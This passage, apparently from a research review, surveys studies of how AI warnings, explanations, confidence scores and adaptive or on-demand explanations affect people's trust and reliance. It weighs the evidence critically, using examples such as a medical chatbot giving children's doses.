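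These figures appeared beside each prediction, so they are not quite a notice that people read in advance, but they help explain why some notices work and others don't. The demonstration in the skin-lesion study was specific, but people could not match it to a case. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is too general because it applies to every case. A useful notice has to describe a group of cases that readers can recognise when they meet one. According to Blanchard and colleagues, an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved people's detection of errors and their appropriate reliance in three domains.

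A warning about children's doses has the same form. A parent always knows whether the patient is a child, and so knows whether the warning applies. A warning that the chatbot is less reliable on "questions poorly represented in its training data" would be much harder to use, even if it were more accurate.

### When experience contradicts the notice

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy figure they had read, although first impressions could persist. This is not reassuring, because the evidence that people learn well from experience is poor.

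In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system labelling 14 images. Some played a military operator looking for threats, and others a moderator protecting children on social media. Control groups saw no errors. Everyone else saw exactly one mistake, always a false alarm, so the system was equally accurate for all of them. Their trust still varied, averaging 2.72 out of 5 when a serious mistake came on the last image and 3.35 when a minor one did.

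Trusting a system less after a serious mistake can be sensible, because such mistakes make it riskier to depend on. The timing of a single mistake is a weaker reason to trust it less, since timing does little to predict what the system will do next. The evidence on timing is also less secure. When Freel and colleagues left out the control groups, timing still had a significant effect, but the particular damage to trust from a serious mistake at the end was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They measured trust only by questionnaire and did not record whether people would have relied on the system.

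People in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues also learned little from thirty rounds of feedback. Participants who saw only the systems' names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. The test scores gave people information they had failed to pick up from experience.

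Experience can also turn people against a notice. In the database course, reading either disclosure made students expect the tutor to be more helpful, while the control group's expectations barely changed. After using the tutor, the students who had read a disclosure lowered their ratings by 1.28 points out of 7, compared with 0.83 in the control group. Apparently some of them took a description of what the tutor was meant to do as a promise that it would work well. Some people who read risk cards about health chatbots also rejected the examples because they had seen better responses. "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used," one of them told Zhou and colleagues. Another attributed the difference to paying for ChatGPT.

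A true warning will often seem false to someone who tests it. Suppose the medical chatbot gets 35 in 100 questions about children's doses wrong, its errors are independent, and a parent who has read the warning checks three answers. About 27 per cent of such parents (0.65 to the third power) would see three correct answers and might conclude that the warning was out of date or did not apply to them. Parents might be more likely to keep believing a notice that gave the error rate and said to expect several right answers in a row than one that said only that the chatbot is unreliable on children's doses.

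No study seems to have tested whether a warning about one kind of question affects which of an AI system's answers people follow over time. Zhou and colleagues showed participants their cards once and measured trust in the same session. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier and safer kinds of question within one experiment. A study could do both by giving people a single chatbot and a warning about children's doses, letting them ask about doses for adults and children over several weeks, and recording which answers they followed.

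## Studies of explanations attached to single outputs

A case-level explanation appears beside the answer it concerns, so users don't have to remember a warning and work out when it applies. For example, the medical chatbot might give a child's dose and add that it used the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle. Other systems highlight the words or measurements that most affected a result, show similar past cases, or describe a small change that would have reversed the result. In many experiments, explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, although in theory users who see its reasons can spot bad ones and reject the answer.

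### Small gains in accuracy, larger gains in trust

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options with or without help from an AI. It reports gains in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. People who received AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no AI (4,589 participants). The gain over people who received AI advice without explanations was only 0.09 (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

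With a gain of 0.09, the average person given explanations would score higher than about 54 per cent of people without them, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. With a gain of 0.52, the figure would be about 70 per cent. In the used-car experiment described below, the standard deviation of people's scores was 11.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 would mean about one more right answer in 100.

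Even this small gain may be exaggerated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, partly by checking whether the researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they had left many participants out of the analysis. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in studies at low risk, where it could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

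Haag measured accuracy and acknowledges that this leaves out trust calibration. People can get more answers right just by following a good AI more often, as in the example of the 100 dose questions. A small average effect can also be the net result of two larger, opposite effects, if explanations help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys. Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that explanations raise trust more reliably than they improve decisions. They don't prove this, because they cover different studies and use different units. Higher trust also doesn't mean better calibration, since an explanation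 doesn't change how often the AI is wrong.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Early research made explanations look more useful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made these people defer to the AI would have raised their scores.

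Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89 per cent right with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88 per cent when they also saw the phrases behind the recommendation.

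The averages hid opposite effects, depending on whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

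Participants often liked explanations that did not make them more accurate. On the law school questions, 63 per cent of people who saw one kind of explanation rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

One reason may be that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. An ordinary user can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation.

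In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when given a neutral explanation than when given none. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme version seemed to reduce it, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

### Explanations and split advice about used cars

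*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports effects separately for right and wrong advice. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The AI assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was correct for 75 per cent of them. Half of the participants saw the AI's reasons. Half also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

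The table shows how often people followed the AI. The last column, the difference between the two rates, measures discrimination.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Verdicts by source as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |

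Explanations significantly increased how often people followed correct advice, but not how often they followed wrong advice. Splitting the advice by source significantly increased both. Neither feature detectably changed how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, but each participant saw only about four cars that the AI got wrong, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

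The split display changed what people did only when the two separate verdicts agreed. For those cars, the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so neither independently confirmed the other. A chatbot that "double-checked" its own answer might reassure parents in the same way, even if it had made the same mistake twice.

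Accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent with neither feature to 66.9 per cent with both, but participants would have reached 75 per cent by always following the AI.

### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations make people follow wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

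Participants then rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the result. Those who saw explanations rated it as more transparent. To study how perceived transparency related to harmful switching, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits the statistical link between two variables into separate paths.

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switching | Coefficient |
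|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

On this account, people can more easily scrutinise an AI that seems transparent, which protects them from some of its errors. But they also see it as more competent and feel less responsible for the answer, and these two effects together outweigh the protection. Neither trust nor responsibility had a significant effect on helpful switching.

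The account is plausible, but a mediation analysis is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not randomly assign whether people found the AI transparent, trusted it or held it responsible. People who like AI may rate it highly on all three and also follow its advice. Others may have rated it highly because they had just followed its advice and wanted to feel that this was reasonable.

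It is especially uncertain whether perceived transparency directly reduces harmful switching. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The relationship became negative only when the analysis held trust and responsibility constant, and both were closely correlated with transparency. The randomised explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switching, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. A stronger test of the responsibility route would tell a random subset of participants that they would have to justify their answers.

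### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Reading an explanation of a law school question can take as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation gives people little reason to check the advice. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

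Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the route, without solving the maze themselves.

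| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, but not on small or medium ones |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | People overrelied more with written directions ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted route |
| Visibility of the mistake | 286 | When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice |
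| Bonus for each right answer | 114 | People overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent |
| Value of the explanation to participants | 76 | People valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read |

The five experiments involved 731 people, and some participants' results appear in more than one row. The researchers expected the highlighted route to help on medium mazes too, but found no clear effect. On the largest mazes, explanations also increased accuracy.

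The size of the bonus limits how much a person can gain by checking the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. Someone who always notices a mistake and finds the right exit then gains an average of 10 cents per maze by checking (0.2 × 50). With a bonus of 1 cent, they gain at most a fifth of a cent, which hardly justifies tracing a long route.

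The same reasoning implies that people will check less as AI systems improve. If the AI were wrong on only one maze in 100, checking would be worth at most half a cent, even with the 50-cent bonus. Someone who stopped checking would follow every wrong answer and have an overreliance rate of 100 per cent, while getting 99 mazes in 100 right. A mistake about a child's medicine could do far more harm than losing 50 cents, so a parent has good reason to check even a very accurate chatbot if there is a practical way to do it.

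Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because anyone who follows a route can see whether it reaches the exit or crosses a wall. A highlighted word in a hotel review does not show whether the review is fake. The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests this is one reason they did not help people spot errors. Fok and Weld similarly emphasise whether people can verify an answer.

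When a chatbot explains a dose, a parent can check the child's weight and the arithmetic but not the amount per kilogram that the chatbot started from. The most useful explanation might therefore be a link to the exact line of the medicine's leaflet that gives this amount. Reading that line would take less effort than searching the leaflet, and the line would give evidence about the medicine rather than describe the chatbot's reasoning.

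### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes less effort to use than an explanation and varies from case to case. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. They scored 89 per cent on beer reviews, compared with 84 for the AI and 82 for people without help. But no group saw the recommendation without the score, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the score.

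Behzad and colleagues did make that comparison in their income-prediction experiment and found that confidence scores helped, but people also followed more of the wrong predictions with high scores. The benefit of a confidence score therefore depends on how well it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues also used the AI's confidence score to decide what to explain. When the score was high, they highlighted the evidence for the AI's recommendation. When it was lower, they also highlighted the evidence for the other answer. People agreed with the lower-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they doubted a recommendation, they still had to find the right answer themselves, and they also had to catch the mistakes that the AI made with high confidence.

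### Marking or hiding doubtful passages

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when some details are right and others wrong, as is common in a chatbot's longer replies. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) studied 148 employees of their company, IBM, to test several ways of handling doubtful details. Each participant read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43 per cent of the factual claims were wrong. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

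| Treatment of the biography | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong details highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Right details highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong details removed, with a mark at each gap | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong details replaced by vague wording | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

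Removing or blurring the incorrect details raised trust significantly compared with the other three versions. This looks like good calibration, because the edited biographies were more accurate and so deserved more trust. People who read them also judged significantly more statements correctly than people who saw the errors marked in orange, but not significantly more than people who read the unchanged text.

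The orange highlights did surprisingly badly, given that they marked exactly the details that were wrong. Some readers may have taken the colour for emphasis. Others may have thought the checking had already been done, which would explain why fewer opened the link, though that difference could be due to chance. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study in which participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". Words may be clearer than colours. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which they also cite, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements.

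The results probably overstate what hiding errors would achieve in a real product, because human fact-checkers had identified the wrong details in advance. A chatbot would need an automatic detector, which would make mistakes. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 43 of them wrong, and a detector removes 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the right ones. The edited answer would have about 60 claims, 9 of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 43 to about 15 per cent, but the remaining errors would be unmarked, and readers who knew that the chatbot removed doubtful claims might be less likely to look for them.

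If the chatbot left out a doubtful medicine dose and marked the gap, the parent would know to ask a pharmacist. Replacing the dose with "a small amount" would make the answer less likely to be strictly false but could make it more dangerous.

### Feedback on whether the answer was right

Explanations may be more useful if people can learn which kinds accompany wrong answers. To learn this, they need outcome feedback, which means finding out the right answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They compared how well people and AI did as a team with how well the better of the two did alone, so a positive result means that the team beat both.

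| What participants received | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The difference between explanations with feedback and those without it is large, at about 0.6 standard deviations, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their groups, and none randomly varied whether people received it, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or better explanations. The positive result for explanations with feedback is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

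Some individual experiments are less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, but explanations still worked no better than confidence scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether people could learn to predict an AI's decisions from its explanations over 20 practice rounds with feedback. The explanations were correct 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Only the group whose explanations were always correct did better than chance on average during practice. If this result holds more widely, feedback may not help much when explanations are only mostly right, and many explanation methods only approximate how the AI reached its answer.

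Feedback is also hard to provide outside an experiment. A parent who gives a child slightly too little medicine may see the fever last another day and not realize the dose was wrong. A developer could instead offer practice questions with known answers, including some that the chatbot gets wrong. The parent would learn from the chatbot's mistakes without risk to a child, but would have to practice before the child got sick.

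### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Another way to make people judge advice more carefully is to have them commit to an answer first. Many experiments already do this to measure how often people switch, so they seldom test whether it helps. It doesn't fully prevent overreliance, since participants in the experiment by Matschak and colleagues all answered first and still made more harmful switches than helpful ones.

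In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first brought people closer to the best overall level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. Answering first may therefore mainly make people stick to their own answers.

Research on cognitive forcing (design features that make people stop and think) supports the same conclusion. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested such features, including a delay before people could see the AI's explanation. The features reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the designs that helped users most.

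Whether making people more reluctant to follow the AI is worthwhile depends on how good its advice is. If the AI is right in three quarters of disagreements, as in the dose example, people who stick with their first answers will keep a mistake more often than they avoid one. The method makes more sense when people know the subject about as well as the AI and tend to follow it too readily.

A parent who doesn't know the dose can't usefully commit to one. But before answering, the chatbot could ask the parent to read the recommended range from the bottle. The parent could then check the answer against a reliable source in seconds. None of these experiments tested this step, and it would delay every parent who asked about a medicine, including those asking about adults' doses, which the chatbot nearly always gets right.

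## Explanations given on demand or fitted to the reader

In most experiments on single answers, everyone in a group saw the same explanation, whether they wanted it or not. Letting people ask for detail could help calibrate trust, but only if they ask when the system is wrong. Giving different readers different versions could also help, but only if the version chosen for them helps more than another would have.

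### The origins of progressive disclosure

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed hiding explanations of AI until users ask for them. Designers of early word processors had done the same with advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. The proposal came from two studies of the E-meter, a program that added up weights for individual words to rate how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

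In the first study, 74 people wrote about emotional experiences using two versions of the program. One showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would use again, and they trusted the two about equally.

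The colours revealed mistakes that the gauge hid. One person could not overlook that the program treated "isolated" as unimportant, when the word expressed the most negative thought in the text. Of the people who preferred the gauge, 24 per cent said that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same word-by-word calculation. Seeing less led some people to think the program was more sophisticated than it was.

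In the second study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the program. Half of them saw the colours only after clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student then tried to click it again, hoping for more. Springer and Whittaker responded with a design in which the program would first show the rating, then a sentence on how it worked, then the most influential words, and eventually all the words and details of the training data.

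They did not test this sequence, but they hoped it would also make people more willing to accept intelligent systems, and they suggested that users may benefit from early feedback that hides errors. Hiding errors conflicts with calibrating trust. The E-meter's ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100, so people who lost some trust when they saw its mistakes had good reason to.

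*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports a more direct test, comparing short and detailed explanations shown all at once or in steps. People given the detailed version in steps took in significantly more of it, and reported about as much mental effort as people given a summary. People given the detailed version all at once did not consistently critique the AI system better than those given a summary. People found the summaries more comfortable but did not evaluate the system better with them. Layering can therefore help people get through a long document, but they still have to apply what they read to particular answers.

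### Questioning an AI about loan applicants

A chat assistant can give detail on demand more flexibly, because users can ask about whatever puzzles them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found mixed evidence on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. In one 199-person experiment it describes, people learned more about an algorithm that predicts graduate admissions from an interactive display than from a static one.

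He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation also helps people rely on an AI in the right cases. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They answered alone, saw the verdict of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. Five groups had different ways of exploring the AI's reasons:

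- The control group saw only the verdict.
- The dashboard group could open five types of explanation on separate tabs, such as the facts that mattered most or the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict.
- The menu-chat group requested the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat window.
- The guided-chat group used a similar chat that also steered them towards the facts behind their own first answer.
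- The free-chat group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4.

| Group | Average time | Switched to right advice when first wrong | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu chat | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Guided chat | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
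| Free chat | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Access to explanations significantly increased overreliance in all four groups that had it. The free-chat group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group at keeping its correct answers, although it spent nearly twice as long on the study. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group would have done better by always following the AI.

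The percentages are rough because each person saw only three wrong verdicts. But everyone answered before seeing the AI, so this should affect every group about equally and is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

He and colleagues report in their abstract that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but people's ratings of their understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the two. On an objective measure, which compared the facts people said they had used with those that most influenced the AI's output, the free-chat group did significantly worse than the other groups given explanations. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made people feel they understood the AI better than they did.

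The experiment does not show whether explanations work better on demand than when everyone sees them automatically, because dashboard users also had to choose what to open. It also does not show how often people would choose to ask for explanations, since chat users had to view at least two before moving on.

### Asking for more when the system is wrong

Detail on demand can prevent overreliance only if people ask for it when an answer is wrong. No direct study of whether they do was found. In Springer and Whittaker's interviews, people kept to a simple theory of how the E-meter worked until its behaviour contradicted it, which suggests that surprise affects when people ask for detail. Several questioned the program's treatment of "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. People can therefore question a system that is right because it surprises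 them, and accept a mistake because it seems plausible.

Suppose the medical chatbot gives 20 wrong answers about doses. A parent finds 5 of them odd and opens the explanations for all 5, but for only one in ten of the other 15, and so checks 6 or 7 of the wrong answers. A pharmacist who finds 15 of them odd and otherwise behaves the same way checks 15 or 16. These figures are invented, but if surprise does prompt people to ask for explanations, an optional layer will help people who already know the subject most.

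### What different readers prefer

Arguments for giving readers different versions of an explanation often combine three claims: different people prefer different explanations, different explanations help different people, and matching versions to readers works better than giving everyone one good version. Each claim needs evidence from a different kind of study.

Even the claim about preferences has mixed support. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) reports a survey in which people generally preferred short, moderately detailed text. How well they knew an app was unrelated to how much detail they wanted.

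Readers may also dislike a version written for them. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared an ordinary AI assistant with one that adapted its answers to the expertise of people taking a test. Experts thought the adapted answers suited their level better, but non-experts thought the ordinary ones did. The paper suggests that the answers adapted for non-experts may still have contained advanced terms.

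In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of automated plans for non-experts, experts in the subject and experts in AI. People tended to rate the adapted versions as easier to understand than the originals. But other participants often couldn't tell who the explanations of a construction project were meant for. They guessed correctly about half the time overall, and only 37 per cent of the time when the explanation was meant for non-experts. So a label such as "for the general public" doesn't guarantee that the text suits those readers.

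### What helps doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four types of AI advice on lay people and doctors. The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation by a language model. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images.

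The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result mainly because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised the result by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would do better than the prediction alone only if the AI were right more than about 58 per cent of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). The overall differences between the four types were not significant,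 but the written explanation did significantly more harm when the AI was wrong.

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the most likely diseases from a photograph. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, but wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's conclusion that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

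The doctors may be less resistant to bad advice than their results suggest. They were right only 11.5 per cent of the time on their own, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have relied on the AI too much, but the accuracy score would not show it. Lay people were right about 70 per cent of the time on their own, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much further.

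Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in tasks by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than the doctors counted as "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. This fits the idea that training protects people, but the definition also includes those who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer.

The evidence is clearer that the explanations affected doctors' and lay people's confidence in their own answers differently. With written explanations, doctors' confidence followed their accuracy more closely than without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). For lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

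### Ability at the task

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares 274 people doing the same task. They identified birds in 12 photographs, answering before and after they saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 7 of them. Some also saw highlighted parts of the picture, similar pictures, or both.

Similar pictures made people more likely to accept correct advice than highlights did, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers. On average, none of the explanations improved discrimination (good switches minus bad ones), which was 30 points with no explanation, 28 with similar pictures, 17 with highlights and 23 with both.

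When Casolin and colleagues divided participants by their accuracy before seeing the AI, they found this pattern only among those who had matched or beaten the AI. The evidence was weak even in that group, and they chose the analysis after collecting the data. Finding the pattern in one group but not the other also doesn't prove that the groups differ, since the second result may just be noisier.

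The finding counts against a rule that skilled people can safely handle any explanation. Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled than others when similar pictures accompanied a wrong suggestion. Perhaps the pictures gave the experts more details to interpret as support for the suggestion.

### Matching versions to readers

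Two groups may not need different versions of an explanation, even if it affects them differently. Suppose a developer tests a plain notice and a technical one on parents and nurses, and measures discrimination with each notice.

| Version (invented figures) | Parents | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 40 points | 50 points |
| Technical notice | 10 points | 45 points |

The technical notice is much worse than the plain one for parents and slightly worse for nurses. Expertise therefore matters, but the developer should still give everyone the plain notice. A second version is worth having only if nurses do better with it.

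Suppose nurses scored 60 with the technical notice and made up one in ten users. The average score would be 41 if everyone received the plain notice and 42 if everyone received the right version. If 5 per cent of parents received the technical notice by mistake, the average would fall to about 40.7, below the score for giving everyone the plain notice. To raise the average, matching therefore has to help the smaller group a lot, or the developer has to misidentify very few readers.

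Xu and colleagues' results somewhat resemble the table. Doctors gained most from the prediction with a confidence score, and that version also misled lay people least when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues argue against a "one-size-fits-all" approach, but one version might suit both groups if the priority is avoiding harm to lay people, as they recommend.

To show that matching explanations to readers works, researchers would have to give some experts and lay people the version meant for them, some the version meant for the other group, and some a single good version meant for everyone, then compare the results. No known experiment has done this for expertise and measured reliance.

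In the closest test, *MisinfoEval* (2024), 157 people judged news claims using explanations that fitted their personal attributes to different degrees. Accuracy was 77 per cent with explanations that were not personalised and higher with well-matched ones. This supports matching in general, but the explanations were not matched to expertise.

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), Hostetter and colleagues fitted a probability tutoring system's explanations to whether students cared more about learning or about finishing efficiently, and the explanations improved learning. The study measured what students learned about probability, so it doesn't show whether they could tell when the tutor was wrong.

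### Explanations that change with a user's trust

A system can also adapt to changes in the same reader. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave lay people science questions and doctors lists of symptoms to diagnose. Participants answered each of 30 problems first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

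With nothing adapting to their trust, doctors accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to correct both errors. Some participants saw a short argument for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and others saw reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table gives the range of results from three versions of the experiment, compared with the results for people who saw neither.

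| What people saw | Error it was meant to reduce | Underreliance and overreliance added together |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument at low trust | Underreliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% |
| Reasons for doubt at high trust | Overreliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% |

The sum of the two errors fell each time, so neither method simply exchanged one error for the other. If supporting arguments made overreliance any worse, the increase was smaller than the fall in underreliance. The same approach seemed to work with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in a test with 30 people per group. Underreliance at low trust was 44 per cent with adaptation and 65 per cent without it, and overreliance at high trust was 42 per cent with adaptation and 56 per cent without it.

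Showing the arguments on every problem worked less well, and showing supporting arguments every time lowered doctors' accuracy. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to showing that it matters who sees an argument, or at least when. But people in the adaptive groups also saw fewer arguments, so they may have paid more attention to each one. To test whether this accounts for the result, researchers would need another group that saw the same number of arguments at random times.

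The lack of random assignment to trust levels also weakens the comparisons. An argument can change someone's trust, so the people whose trust was still low later in the experiment may have differed between groups. Some of the benefit at high trust may not require an explanation. In a further test on science questions, making people wait 10 seconds before they could accept the AI's advice also reduced overreliance.

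Low trust is sometimes justified. In one version of the experiment, the AI was overconfident and right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people answering alone. Supporting arguments still improved accuracy there, but a rule that responds only to low trust would also produce them for a system that deserved low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people. A company could easily show users the arguments that win over doubters and leave out the reasons for doubt.

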